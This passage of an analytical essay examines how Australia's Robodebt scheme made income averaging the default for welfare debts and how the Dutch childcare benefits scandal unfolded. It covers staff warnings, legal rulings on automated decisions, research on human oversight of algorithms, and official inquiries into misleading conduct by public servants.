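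The old practice also sometimes overestimated a person's fortnightly income, although the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that this had apparently been uncommon and had led to few complaints. A failed search for payslips doesn't show that someone earned the same amount every fortnight. Under the reasoning the Federal Court later adopted, a debt based only on averaged tax data was invalid, however hard the officer had looked for better evidence. But because officers looked for other evidence first, they had to average far less often.

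### How the exception became the default

The idea of dropping the investigation came from DHS's compliance branch in early 2014. A discussion paper of 28 March proposed sending recipients the tax data with a warning that it might lead to a debt. Recipients could phone DHS to discuss it, but if they did nothing, DHS would apply the data. Jason Ryman, a director in the branch, asked colleagues why they needed "additional verification to apply and assess trusted third party data".

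An employer's annual total may well be reliable, but DHS had to make an assumption to get fortnightly earnings from it. Ryman acknowledged in his email that the branch would have to make assumptions about "smoothing income over an extended period". In a minute that June, he wrote that departmental policy allowed averaging only as a last resort, when neither the recipient nor anyone else could supply the information, and he proposed to influence that policy.

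In July a DHS lawyer raised concerns about the accuracy of the debts. The suggested solution was to tell people they might have a debt without quoting an amount, so the averaged income would have been used only as a reason to ask questions. Ryman wrote in August that this "would appear to defeat the purpose". By then, the branch evidently wanted to use the average to calculate the debt.

In November the branch counted 260,000 customers with a discrepancy for 2013–14, and it had enough staff to review about 30,000 of them. It planned to keep the traditional method for the highest-risk cases and calculate the others automatically. An officer would therefore have looked into the earnings of the people DHS had most reason to suspect, and the rest would have received an averaged debt.

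DHS also tested averaging on its stored data. For 2010–11, averaging produced an overpayment in 94% of cases. According to a summary covering three years, it increased debts by 13.06%. This overall figure gives little indication of the effect on individual recipients, because it could come from a small error in every debt or from very large errors in a minority of them.

That month, an official at DSS, the policy department, objected that it was unclear how anyone at DHS could "validly make a determination about the amount of a debt" in this way. Whoever had the legal power to decide would have a figure but would not have found out what the person had earned.

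DHS nevertheless began with a manual phase because the software was not ready. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, the whole point of this phase was to apply default averaging by hand. An officer's role changed as follows:

| Stage | If the recipient did not reply | What the officer could still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2015 | An officer sought pay details elsewhere and averaged only if that failed | Whether there was enough evidence for a debt |
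| Manual phase from July 2015 | An officer applied the average | Very little, because the average was the prescribed outcome |
| OCI in 2016 | The software applied the average | Nothing, unless the case reached staff for another reason |
| Later versions from 2017 | An officer tried to phone before DHS applied the average | Mainly whether to help the person or give her more time |

Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful robodebt findings laid bare* quotes the Royal Commission's statement that the government heralded the system as a "technological triumph". The software allowed DHS to process far more cases. But the debts became unreliable because of a new instruction about what to do when someone didn't answer, which DHS could give to people as well as to a computer.

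IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* reported that the Royal Commission called the removal of "the human element" a key factor in the harm. In the same article, Raymond Sun, a lawyer at Herbert Smith Freehills, summed up the Commission's message as "There should have been a human in the loop". But a human in the loop wasn't enough in the manual phase, because the officer still had to apply the average. According to the Royal Commission, the later software had "no ability to move outside of specific and defined action" (iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*). To do better than the software, an officer would have needed permission to reject the average.

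### Was it still the same method?

DHS maintained that it had not changed how it calculated debts. In January 2017, during the first wave of bad press, Karen Harfield, who ran its customer compliance division, sent her superior an explanation that specialist staff had drafted. The explanation said that averaging dated back to at least 1981 and that DHS used it only when the customer did not provide the details. It also said that customers now had to supply information that DHS had previously obtained from employers, which was a large change.

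DHS's position has some merit. Under both the old and the new practice, it knew a person's annual income but not the fortnightly figures, and had given them a chance to provide those figures. In one case, the first tier of the AAT accepted averaging as reasonable "in the absence of information about actual earnings".

The National Anti-Corruption Commission accepts, as the Royal Commission had, that Ryman and his manager, Scott Britton, honestly saw no difference in principle between the two practices. Two senior officials at DSS at first thought that default averaging would require new legislation, but changed their minds before Cabinet's spending committee approved the scheme. People could make the underlying mistake in good faith, although the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that another official had deliberately misled DSS about averaging. It attributes much of the confusion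 to ignorance of the law. The compliance branch's leaders relied on the policy guide and, more often, on their impression of what DHS had always done.

An officer may lack fortnightly income figures because she has asked everyone likely to have them and still couldn't get them, or because one letter went unanswered and she asked no one else.

In a hypothetical example, 600 people do not reply, and employers or banks could supply accurate records for 540 of them. Under the old practice, officers would get those records and average the income of at most the remaining 60 people. Under the default, DHS averages the income of all 600. It uses the same formula at least ten times as often, and in nine cases out of ten it could have found out what the person earned.

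DHS's plans also show that it could not have meant averaging to remain rare. It proposed about 867,000 interventions over three years, but its officers could investigate only 30,000 a year and would have needed almost 29 years to get through them all. The estimated savings of $1.2 billion depended on averaging automatically when people failed to respond. According to The New Daily's *Robodebt inquiry probes department role* (2022), Harfield agreed at the Royal Commission that it had been incorrect to call averaging a last resort, although others had described it to her that way.

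Once averaging became the default, officers also no longer needed a reason to use it on a particular file. Instead, someone had to give a reason to stop it, and under OCI that was usually the recipient.

### Warnings from Centrelink staff

In early 2016, before the online system had handled any cases, Queensland compliance officer Colleen Taylor wrote to her supervisor and the compliance help desk that averaging income would create false debts. She wrote that staff were "being asked to ignore evidence that no debt exists", which she considered a request to commit fraud. The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* quotes her message.

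Taylor's account is important because, as an experienced officer, she could open a file and recognise that a debt was false, but under her instructions she could not act on it. In February 2017 she emailed the Secretary of DHS, the department's most senior official. The Canberra Times reported that she retired that July, after her warnings that the government was "stealing" from vulnerable people had gone unheeded.

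Luke Baker, who reviewed disputed debts as an authorised review officer from 2014 to 2017, told the Royal Commission that the debt team used to send an explanation with each debt. Under Robodebt, debts came without one, and their basis seemed "bizarre or magical" to him. He also said that staff had no training in reviewing averaged decisions (InDaily's *Centrelink staffer and client last two witnesses at robodebt royal commission* (2023)).

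Without an explanation, a reviewer can repeat the calculation and get the same answer. To find the error, the reviewer has to ask whether there was any reason to believe the person's income was steady. Internal review could therefore confirm a false debt even if the reviewer was conscientious.

DHS also brought in short-term employees who lacked the expertise to deal with the volume of inquiries, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. New staff were less likely than someone like Taylor to notice that a debt made no sense, or to know how DHS had handled such cases before.

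Other staff accounts are harder to verify. *More Robodebt frontline staff accounts posted ahead of Royal Commission's final report* (Johnson, 2023) describes anonymous submissions claiming that frontline workers and their bosses knew the debt recovery was illegal. *Whistleblower alleges Services Australia threatened her over robodebt involvement* (Neilson, 2026) reports on a Federal Court case that another compliance officer, Jeannie-Marie Blake, brought against the Commonwealth. She alleges she was mistreated after telling her superiors about her concerns, including that it was "wrong to average incomes". Her allegations were untested when Neilson reported them in July 2026.

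Budget targets made it harder for managers to respond to such concerns. Harfield told the Royal Commission that by about September 2016 she knew averaging was affecting more recipients than DHS had intended. Senior staff resisted an overhaul because the budget required more interventions, according to The New Daily's *Top staff resistant to robodebt overhaul* (2022). Harfield was describing a target for the program, not a quota for each officer, but setting cases aside to write to employers would still have put the program further behind its target. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme later recommended "genuine and receptive consultation with frontline staff" on new programs.

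### What Dutch reviewers received

Dutch reviewers did not see the risk score or the reasons for it, and Amnesty International called the lack of reasons a "black hole of accountability".

Suppose the model gives a mother a high score because she pays a small contribution, lives far from the nursery and isn't Dutch. If the reviewer knew the distance had raised the score, she could ask about it and perhaps learn that the nursery is next to the mother's workplace. Without the reasons, the reviewer has to look for anything that might be wrong. She also can't object that nationality is a bad reason to check someone, because she doesn't know it played a part.

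One advantage of withholding the score was that a reviewer could not be influenced by whether an application had scored 0.81 or 0.99. But she could still guess that most of the files on her desk were there because they had looked risky, and she might then read an ambiguous invoice less generously than she would have in a random sample.

The Dutch reviewer had more independence than an Australian officer who had to apply income averaging, because she could find that the application was correct. But if part of the childcare bill was unpaid, the all-or-nothing rule prevented her from reducing the benefit in proportion.

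The tax authorities also had a financial reason to find errors. Amnesty International argues that the need to prove the system's efficiency encouraged them to take back as much money as possible, even if the accusations were unfounded. They were required to earn back €25 million a year in supervision costs, which supports part of this argument, although the requirement applied to more than the cases the model selected.

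Amnesty also argues that the model adapted over time with "no meaningful human oversight". This slightly overstates the problem, since staff retrained the model and removed the nationality indicator in 2018. The criticism is fairer when applied to the review of individual cases. A reviewer could correct a wrong suspicion about one family but could not tell whether the model was wrongly flagging thousands of others in the same way.

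### Do people correct a biased algorithm?

Many proposals for safer automated decisions rely on a person to catch the mistakes. Gaudeul and colleagues (2025) tested this for the European Commission's research centre in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, an experiment with 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The participants made hiring or lending decisions with advice from either an AI system designed to be fair or a generic one that discriminated.

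The participants were equally likely to follow the advice of either system, so human oversight did not prevent the discrimination. In interviews afterwards, professionals said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness. A benefits official works under different rules, but she may face a similar conflict if her office has to recover a set amount of money.

In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) found that people did not defer more to an algorithm's prediction than to the same prediction from a human expert. Their three experiments, run in the Netherlands with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants, tested cases where other information suggested the prediction might be wrong. In the second experiment, people were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype, whichever source it came from.

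The third experiment tested civil servants and did not show this effect of stereotypes. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran it shortly after the childcare benefits scandal and suggested that officials had become more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but if it is right, the result may not show how Dutch officials would have behaved in 2014.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael and colleagues, 2025) gives a more favourable picture of human judgement. It reports a field experiment in which a Wisconsin court randomly varied whether the judge saw a risk tool's recommendation before deciding on cash bail. The recommendations did not make the judge's decisions more accurate, and the algorithm alone did worse than the judge. Unlike a Centrelink officer in the manual phase, the judge was free to ignore the recommendation.

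If the results carry over to benefits offices, a reviewer who sees only one case at a time is a poor safeguard against a biased system. Someone also has to compare outcomes for different groups. Robodebt's default had a more basic problem, because often no official considered whether the averaged income was right for that person.

### When the law treats an output as a decision

In Australia, section 6A of the Social Security (Administration) Act 1999 allows the Secretary to arrange for computer programs under the Secretary's control to make social security decisions. The law treats a program's decision as the Secretary's own, so a recipient can seek a review even if no official looked at her file.

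Section 6A treats a program's decision as the Secretary's, but it does not make the decision correct. If the Secretary could not lawfully find a debt from averaged income alone, a program could not do so either. Robodebt's legal defect would have remained even if an official had checked every calculation and signed every notice.

Without such a provision, it can be unclear whether a computer-generated letter contains a decision at all. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a tax officer entered details into a computer system that produced a template letter. The letter told Pintarich that the ATO would accept a lump sum, and that the sum included an estimate of the interest he owed. He paid it, but the ATO later claimed that he still owed interest, which it had never decided to waive.

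The Full Federal Court agreed with the ATO by two to one. The majority held that a decision generally requires someone to reach a conclusion through a mental process and then express it. The officer had not reached a conclusion about the interest, so the letter did not record a decision to cancel it. Justice Kerr dissented because he thought the legal idea of a decision had to keep up with technology, and that the ATO should not be able to disown a letter it had sent in its own name.

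*Pintarich* concerned tax law and did not decide how section 6A applies to welfare debts, but both can work against citizens. A welfare recipient could owe money because the law attributed a program's output to the Secretary, while a taxpayer could not rely on a computer-generated letter because no official had intended its contents. Kerr's view seems fairer to someone who receives an official letter, since she cannot know what the officer was thinking.

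In Europe, by contrast, Article 22 of the GDPR, which has applied since May 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. One exception lets a country authorise such decisions by law if it provides suitable safeguards. Dutch law does this for some automated decisions that do not involve profiling, so a computer may still calculate an ordinary benefit.

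The EU's data protection law restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing, which seemed to let an organisation avoid the rule by having a computer produce a score and a person make the final decision. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her SCHUFA score. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the organisation that receives it "draws strongly" on it. The court was working from a finding that a low score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases. If only the bank's refusal had counted as the decision, the customer would have had trouble finding out how SCHUFA reached the score, because the bank didn't know.

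The Dutch tax office relied heavily on the model's score to choose whom to check, and a new applicant went without her benefit while she waited. If the wait lasted months, there is a good argument that the selection significantly affected her before any official had looked at her documents. The argument is weaker for a later decision to reclaim the benefit, which did not rest on the score. The ruling came four years after the office stopped using the model, and Article 22 had applied only during the last year and a half of its use.

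The European data protection authorities' 2018 guidance on Article 22 of the GDPR requires meaningful oversight by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. A compliance officer decided to use Deanna Amato's averaged income to calculate her debt, but DHS's instructions left the officer no real choice once the phone calls had failed. Australia is outside the GDPR, but a decision like that would probably have counted as automated under the European test.

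## Why did Australia take more than four years to stop?

Officials at DSS identified the legal problem with income averaging in November 2014, eight months before Robodebt began. The government stopped relying on averaging in November 2019. In those five years it received much the same warning from its own staff, from tribunal members and from an outside law firm. Some recipients were slow to pass the warnings on. Others misrepresented them, left them in draft, or fixed one person's debt and kept pursuing the rest.

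### The advice of late 2014

DHS needed the support of DSS, which was responsible for social security law. Officers from the two departments discussed the idea for Robodebt at meetings in October 2014. One DSS officer who attended later told the National Anti-Corruption Commission that the proposal had seemed laughable, and another said he had thought it so bad that he wanted to swear. Neither said so to DHS, which probably left the meetings believing that DSS liked the idea.

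DSS then asked its own policy experts and lawyers. David Mason, a policy official, replied within a week, on 7 November. He doubted that anyone at DHS could validly decide the amount of a debt this way. He also warned that some debts would be too high and that DSS could not let any of them "reach a tribunal". If a recipient asked for a review, DHS would have to investigate the debt properly after all.

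The legal advice took another six weeks and was much milder than Mason's criticism that the proposal was flawed. In a single sentence, a DSS lawyer wrote that a debt calculated by smoothing income over a year "may not be derived consistently with the legislative framework", wording that left more room for someone who wanted to go ahead.

This advice arrived on 18 December, around the start of the Christmas shutdown, and nobody at DSS told DHS about it before the break. Murray Kimber, a DSS branch manager, had written to colleagues in mid-November that they would drop the idea and tell DHS once the lawyers had replied. DHS therefore spent those weeks drafting a Cabinet proposal for a scheme that DSS regarded as abandoned.

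DHS's compliance branch had meanwhile decided that the law did not prevent averaging. Jason Ryman, the director who developed the idea, believed that a provision of the Social Security Act already allowed it and that only departmental policy ruled it out. In October an employee of the branch looked up the legislation and agreed with him. The branch's draft proposal in December included a checklist on which someone had answered "yes" to whether DHS had assessed the legal risk and "no" to whether the measure needed legislation. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found no evidence that anyone had consulted DHS's lawyers about the draft or the checklist.

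Ryman wrote to a DHS lawyer on 8 January 2015 to ask whether the branch could automatically apply an outcome when a customer failed to respond. His question did not mention averaging, so a lawyer could have answered it without considering whether an average proves what someone earned in a given fortnight.

### How averaging disappeared from the Cabinet proposal

DHS knew of DSS's objection by late January 2015. In February, DHS officials told ministers in a written briefing, the Executive Minute, that according to DSS the measure would need a change in the law. Scott Morrison, then the social services minister, signed the minute on 20 February and agreed that the departments should work on the necessary changes.

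Eleven days later, the draft proposal for Cabinet did not mention averaging or legal risk, and it stated that no legislation was required. Justice Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, quotes the Royal Commission's account of this reversal at length. The Royal Commission called the proposal's crucial sentence false: "The new approach will not change how income is assessed or overpayments calculated".

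People could read the sentence in opposite ways. Ryman and his manager thought DHS had always averaged incomes when it lacked better information, so the sentence could have seemed true to them. A DSS official who knew that averaging had been a last resort would have taken it to mean that DHS had dropped the idea of averaging by default. A Cabinet minister with no background in welfare administration could not have known from it that averaging was involved.

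DSS officials seem to have read it the second way and stopped asking for legislation. The National Anti-Corruption Commission concluded that Mark Withnell, the DHS general manager in charge of this work, had intentionally misled them while the departments were preparing the proposal.

In October 2014 one of Withnell's managers sent DSS an analysis of the 866,857 unexamined discrepancies. Withnell objected five minutes later that "now we have given away control of it!" and the manager withdrew the email. The heads of the two departments had signed an agreement to cooperate and share advice only five days earlier. Withnell's objection suggests that he already saw DSS's involvement as a threat to the measure, though it doesn't prove that he deceived anyone the following March.

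In November 2014 he expected savings of close to $1 billion over four years, although he had acknowledged the day before that the measure depended on DSS's advice about how to treat income. In January he circulated a draft of the ministerial briefing in which the predicted savings more than covered the cost of all the other proposals. If DSS had insisted on new legislation, DHS would have had to delay the measure that paid for the others, and Parliament might have rejected the legislation.

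### The complaints of early 2017

By January 2017 the press had published many stories about people billed for debts they did not owe. The Royal Commission thought that Robodebt's "unfairness, probable illegality and cruelty became apparent" at this point, and that the government should then have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme.

DHS treated the complaints mainly as evidence of a badly run rollout. It paused the OCI to improve the letters and screens. This was reasonable, since many people had complained about them. But anyone who got a clearer letter and still did not reply would have their income averaged as before.

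The Royal Commission found that Alan Tudge, who became human services minister in February 2016, had used information about social security recipients in the media to distract from the scheme's problems and discourage commentary about them. It called this an abuse of his power, made worse because many of the people affected depended on his department for their livelihood. Tudge rejected the finding. Whatever he intended, recipients who saw the government discussing another person's welfare history in the newspapers had good reason not to complain.

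### How DSS misled the Ombudsman

The Commonwealth Ombudsman opened an investigation that January and had a better chance than any journalist of finding the 2014 advice. His staff met DSS officials on 16 January. According to the Royal Commission, neither Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary, nor Catherine Halbert, who managed payments policy, told them the advice existed.

In February the Ombudsman's office asked DSS for any legal advice it had on averaging. By then DSS had obtained a second, more favourable opinion. The Royal Commission found that this opinion was wrong and that someone had pressured the lawyer who wrote it. DSS sent the Ombudsman's office both opinions in one document, along with an explanation of why they differed. It claimed that the 2014 lawyer had been considering a different proposal, and that legislation was no longer necessary because DHS had adjusted its plans in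 2015 in response to DSS's concerns.

The Royal Commission found that the instructions DSS had given the lawyer in 2014 plainly showed this last claim to be false, but DSS did not send them.

In April 2017 the Ombudsman concluded that the OCI complied with the law and with policy. DHS resumed and expanded the program, and the government could now cite an independent report whenever someone questioned the program's legality.

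The Royal Commission and the National Anti-Corruption Commission agree that Wilson knowingly misled the Ombudsman, but that does not fully excuse the Ombudsman's office. The Act tied benefits to fortnightly income, so even without a DSS legal opinion, an investigator could have asked how a yearly total could establish what someone earned each fortnight. In the preface to her Royal Commission report, Catherine Holmes included the Ombudsman's office among the checks and balances whose ineffectiveness she found disheartening.

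### Tribunal rulings that stayed private

Recipients who lost an internal review could appeal to the AAT's first tier, AAT1. According to Bill Shorten in *Transcript by The Hon Bill Shorten MP*, its members made a series of decisions from 2016 that questioned the legal basis for averaging. Shorten was a Labor minister criticising his political opponents, but the Royal Commission's account is similar. Terry Carney, then a tribunal member, made the first of his five such decisions on 8 March 2017, a month before the Ombudsman reported that the OCI complied with the law.

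Carney's ruling helped only the person who had appealed. AAT1 did not publish its decisions, so other recipients and their lawyers could not read it. If DHS or DSS thought he was wrong, they could appeal to the second tier, where the case would become public. The Canberra Times quotes the Royal Commission's finding that DHS instead "felt free to reject the reasoning in those decisions" and kept averaging incomes. DSS avoided the bad publicity that would have followed if people had known what the tribunal was deciding, and how often.

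The government had a strong financial incentive not to appeal its defeats in AAT1. Over the life of the scheme, it unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, or roughly $4,070 each. Accepting a defeat meant giving up one debt of about that size, while losing a public appeal would have put all the others at risk.

In its defence, DHS could point to at least one AAT1 decision that had accepted averaging when there was no information about actual earnings. But if tribunal members disagreed about a question affecting hundreds of thousands of people, DHS had a reason to appeal and get an authoritative answer.

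Some officials may not have understood the tribunal's rulings. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that Elizabeth Bundy admitted to the Royal Commission that she had never read an important 2017 ruling that the debts had no legal force, although she ran internal reviews at DHS. Mason had written in 2014 that DSS could not let these debts reach a tribunal. When they did, nobody made sure that the people running the scheme received the results.

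### The Clayton Utz draft

Renée Leon became Secretary of DHS in October 2017. During 2018 she asked the department's chief counsel, Annette Musolino, several times about claims that the scheme was unlawful. The Royal Commission found that Musolino had dishonestly overstated the arguments for averaging, in part by citing a legal principle that she knew did not exist. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later investigated the same matter and found no corrupt conduct by Musolino.

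Meanwhile, DSS asked the law firm Clayton Utz for an opinion. In August 2018 the firm sent a draft advising that the Act did not allow officials to work out a recipient's fortnightly income by averaging ATO data. DSS's own staff had suspected this in 2014, but the firm's advice was firmer. DSS never had the draft finalised, and Robodebt continued for another 15 months.

A department can avoid having a settled legal position by leaving legal advice in draft, because nobody has to accept or reject a draft. There can also be good reasons not to finalise advice, such as when the facts have changed or the lawyers still have questions. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that both departments finalise draft legal advice within three months or record why they had decided not to.

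### Masterton and the Solicitor-General

In February 2019 Victoria Legal Aid brought the first Federal Court challenge to the scheme, on behalf of Madeleine Masterton, a Melbourne nurse. DHS could not ignore a court ruling as it had ignored AAT1 decisions, and its lawyers warned that it would probably lose if a judge ruled on averaging. DHS then recalculated Masterton's debt and found that she owed nothing, so the court had no debt to rule on.

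This correction was right for Masterton, and DHS could have made it before she sued. It also delayed a ruling that would have helped everyone else. Victoria Legal Aid already had another client, Deanna Amato, and sued on her behalf in June. DHS recalculated her debt too, but it had also taken her tax refund, which made it harder to argue that the court had nothing left to decide.

The litigation finally led the government to ask the Solicitor-General, who advised in September 2019 that aspects of averaging did not comply with social security law. His reasoning was similar to that of Mason, Carney and Clayton Utz, but his opinion carried much more weight within government. Officials couldn't treat it as one tribunal member's view or as an unfinished draft, and they had a court case coming up. They still did not stop relying solely on averages until November, eight days before the court made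 its orders in Amato's case.

### What the two inquiries found

The Royal Commission largely blamed the delay on the behaviour of people in government. Holmes wrote that there had been remarkably little interest in whether the scheme was legal, and that public servants had gone to great lengths "to oblige ministers on a quest for savings". She also found dishonesty and collusion to keep the legal problem from coming to light. She summed up what had gone wrong as "venality, incompetence and cowardice" (The New Daily, 2023).

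She referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission in a sealed chapter. The commission decided in April 2024 not to investigate any of them. After complaints, its inspector found that the Commissioner had mishandled a conflict of interest involving one of the six. Geoffrey Nettle, a former High Court judge, then reconsidered the referrals and recommended investigating all six people. A deputy commissioner heard the six and 33 other witnesses in private in 2025 and reported in March 2026.

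| Person and role | Royal Commission's sealed chapter | National Anti-Corruption Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Mark Withnell, general manager at DHS | Knew of the averaging and of DSS's objection but did nothing to ensure that Cabinet was told | Serious corrupt conduct: intentionally misled DSS officers in 2015 |
| Serena Wilson, deputy secretary of DSS | Knowingly misled the Ombudsman | Serious corrupt conduct: intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017 |
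| Catherine Halbert, group manager at DSS | Knowingly misled the Ombudsman | No corrupt conduct |
| Annette Musolino, chief counsel of DHS | Dishonestly failed to advise in 2017 that averaging was unlawful, and overstated the case for it in 2018 | No corrupt conduct |
| Kathryn Campbell, Secretary of DHS until 2017 | Knowingly took part in misleading Cabinet's spending committee, and tried to keep the legal problem from the Ombudsman | No corrupt conduct |
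| Scott Morrison, social services minister in 2015 | May have known that the proposal was misleading, or dishonestly avoided asking | No corrupt conduct |

The National Anti-Corruption Commission did not refer Withnell or Wilson for prosecution. It could make findings on the balance of probabilities, but a criminal court would need proof beyond reasonable doubt and could not consider key admissions and statements from the investigation.

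The inquiries disagree less than the table might suggest, because corrupt conduct has a statutory definition, which covers conduct such as a breach of public trust or interference with the honest performance of an official's duties. An official can be careless, or fail badly at her job, without meeting that definition. In making its findings, the National Anti-Corruption Commission also applied the *Briginshaw* approach to serious allegations, the same approach Carney had invoked on behalf of people accused of owing money to Centrelink.

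But they do disagree about who was dishonest. Part of the case against Campbell was that in 2017 she had told the consultancy PwC not to deliver a report on Robodebt, so that the Ombudsman would not learn of the scheme's legal problems. The National Anti-Corruption Commission required PwC to hand over any record of such an instruction. PwC produced eight documents, none of which recorded one, though someone could still have given the instruction orally.

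The deputy commissioner also asked both departments for records showing whether DSS had agreed to drop its warning about legislation. Most of what they produced duplicated documents the investigators already had. Campbell said she could not remember her deputy, Malisa Golightly, telling her that DSS had agreed. So it is still hard to establish exactly what senior people at DHS believed in March 2015.

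### What should Morrison have noticed?

The Royal Commission concluded that Morrison had allowed Cabinet to be misled because he did not make an obvious inquiry. In February 2015 he signed a briefing on a measure that used averaging and, according to his own department, needed new legislation. In March he took Cabinet's spending committee a proposal that supposedly needed none. He knew that the proposal still involved averaging, and nobody had explained why legislation was no longer considered necessary. Under the Cabinet Handbook, ministers were responsible for the accuracy of the advice they put forward.

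Morrison rejected this. He told the Royal Commission that he respected the experience of public servants, set the policy direction and expected them to deliver it. He also testified that officials had told him DHS had an established practice of averaging income when a customer did not respond and there was no other evidence. If they had told him this, he could have concluded that the lawyers had reconsidered the question and found no need for a new law. The Royal Commission called this testimony untrue.

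The National Anti-Corruption Commission was more sympathetic to Morrison. Canberra Daily reported that it attributed his failure to realise that the advice was misleading to shortcomings in the departments. Its other findings lend this some support. DHS staff honestly thought averaging by default was an old practice, and Withnell had misled the DSS officials who might otherwise have warned the minister. Morrison had been in the job for three months and was responsible for 51 budget proposals.

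Still, this was a major item among the 51, expected to produce most of the savings in a $1.7 billion package. He had agreed in writing that officials should work on the legislation, and he could have asked why it disappeared.

The Royal Commission thought that if Morrison had asked Wilson, she would have told him that DHS had apparently changed its mind about using averaging. Morrison knew that it hadn't, so one of them would have had a good chance of noticing the contradiction. His failure to ask is compatible with the finding that he was not corrupt, since a minister can miss an obvious question without being dishonest. But the departments' shortcomings do not explain why he missed it, because he already had both pieces of contradictory information.

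### Blunder or deception?

When Murphy approved the first class action settlement in 2021, he thought it should have been obvious to senior public servants and the responsible ministers that many recipients did not earn a steady income. But he saw little evidence that they had actually known the scheme was unlawful, and wrote that between a blunder and a conspiracy, "one should usually choose a stuff up".

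This was a fair reading of the evidence he had. Two years later the Royal Commission published many thousands of documents, many of which the class action's lawyers had never seen. The lawyers used the new evidence to allege misfeasance in public office by five senior officials at the two departments. Misfeasance requires that an official knew she was acting unlawfully or was recklessly indifferent to it, and knew or did not care that people would probably be harmed. In June 2026 Beach approved a second, much larger settlement that covered this claim, which never went to trial. He thought the case for misfeasance was stronger from 2017 onwards than in 2015.

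Ignorance of the law can explain much of the failure in 2014 and 2015. Ryman's branch relied on its own reading of the Act, and people who believed that DHS had always averaged incomes saw no reason to ask whether it could do so by default. They didn't see that the process had changed in kind, which helps explain how honest officials could help design an unlawful scheme. It doesn't explain the conduct of Withnell, who the National Anti-Corruption Commission found had deliberately misled the department that had spotted the problem.

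Ignorance explains less convincingly why the scheme continued in 2017. DSS had its own legal advice on file, and Wilson concealed the significance of that advice from the Ombudsman. Carney's objection to averaging also applied regardless of how long welfare agencies had used it.

Budget pressure affected both periods. When Morrison gave his "welfare cop" interview in January 2015, Golightly sent Campbell a link to it, and Campbell agreed that the language had been significant to her. The Royal Commission described a "pervasive sense of pressure" that filtered down through management. This pressure helps explain why so few people wanted a definite legal answer, which could only have cost the government money. It cannot be the whole explanation, because plenty of departments have savings targets and do not raise unlawful debts.

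Officials and ministers also relied on one another's approval. Cabinet relied on Morrison, who relied on the departments. DSS accepted what DHS told it about averaging, and the Ombudsman accepted what DSS told him. By mid-2017 a DHS official with doubts could point to the Ombudsman's report, although its conclusion about the law depended partly on DSS's misleading account of what DHS had planned. Each approval made the scheme look better supported, but nobody had established that a debt could lawfully be based on an average.

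Murphy's preferred explanation, that Robodebt was a blunder, therefore still fits much of how the scheme began, but it understates the deception that helped the scheme get through Cabinet and past the Ombudsman. Deception explains less of the last two and a half years, because DHS could disregard the AAT1 rulings without lying to anyone, and DSS could leave the Clayton Utz advice in draft. If Withnell and Wilson had been honest, the scheme might well have stopped in 2015 or 2017. But even after they had misled their colleagues and the Ombudsman, other officials had enough information to stop it at least a year earlier than they did.

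## Why did the Dutch state keep reclaiming benefits for so long?

The Benefits Office applied the all-or-nothing rule until the end of 2019. A government advisory committee found that some of the office's staff had concluded by 2013 that it was disproportionate to refuse a whole year's benefit over the smallest shortfall. They planned to treat such cases differently, but the plan was never carried out. Australian officials concealed doubts about whether Robodebt was legal, but Dutch officials had less reason to do so because the Council of State, the highest court for benefit disputes, repeatedly upheld the Dutch rule as lawful.

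### Ministers with doubts

In late 2012 officials advised Frans Weekers, the junior finance minister, not to reclaim every year's benefit from parents who used an agency called Appelbloesem. They thought the consequences would be harsh and might attract bad publicity. Weekers wanted to be more lenient and ask the parents only for the contribution they had not paid. Then, on 19 December, the Council of State upheld a demand for repayment of a full benefit. His officials told him the law allowed no other option, and he gave in.

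The Parlementaire ondervragingscommissie Kinderopvangtoeslag reports that the Benefits Office had itself chosen the strict reading of the law and asked the courts to confirm it. After they did, officials presented that reading to the minister as a legal requirement. He could still have proposed changing the law. Senior officials from the two ministries involved discussed a change in early 2013 but never put a proposal to their ministers.

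Two years later, after a similar case at an agency called De Parel, tax officials warned Weekers's successor, Eric Wiebes, that the rule could cause parents serious financial trouble. They had suggested to the Ministry of Social Affairs that the state reclaim only the unpaid contribution. Wiebes liked the idea and offered to raise it with Lodewijk Asscher, the social affairs minister, if the officials could not agree. During 2015 it became clear that Asscher's officials did not want the change, but Wiebes forgot his offer and nobody reminded him.

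Asscher also received warnings. His officials told him in August 2013 that full repayment seemed a very heavy penalty for parents who had believed an agency's advertisements for "free childcare". Victims of the Appelbloesem case wrote to him that December and again in June 2014. He focused on a new system in which the state would pay childcare providers directly. Parents remained under the old rule while officials worked on the new system for more than three years, until his successor for childcare, Tamara van Ark, dropped it in April 2018.

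In late 2013 Asscher had also approved a project to drive bad childminding agencies out of business. One method was to cut off an agency's income by stopping the benefits of parents with faulty paperwork. The project proposal called these parents "fraudulent parents", although it noted that most parents and agencies had problems with their contracts or time records. Asscher testified that he had not realised he was agreeing to pursue agencies by stopping parents' benefits.

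MPs were not pressing for leniency either. In 2014 they rejected a motion calling for some relaxation and an investigation into how harsh and widespread the reclaims were, according to *Lessen uit de kinderopvangtoeslagzaken* (2021), the Council of State's review of its own record.

Senior tax officials assumed, without figures, that only 20% of a suspect group were innocent. They knew that checks on whole groups could harm innocent parents, and in 2015 they noted that they should inform their political leaders about this "dilemma". The item stayed on their action list for a long time and then disappeared. Wiebes could not recall anyone raising it with him.

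### The Palmen memo

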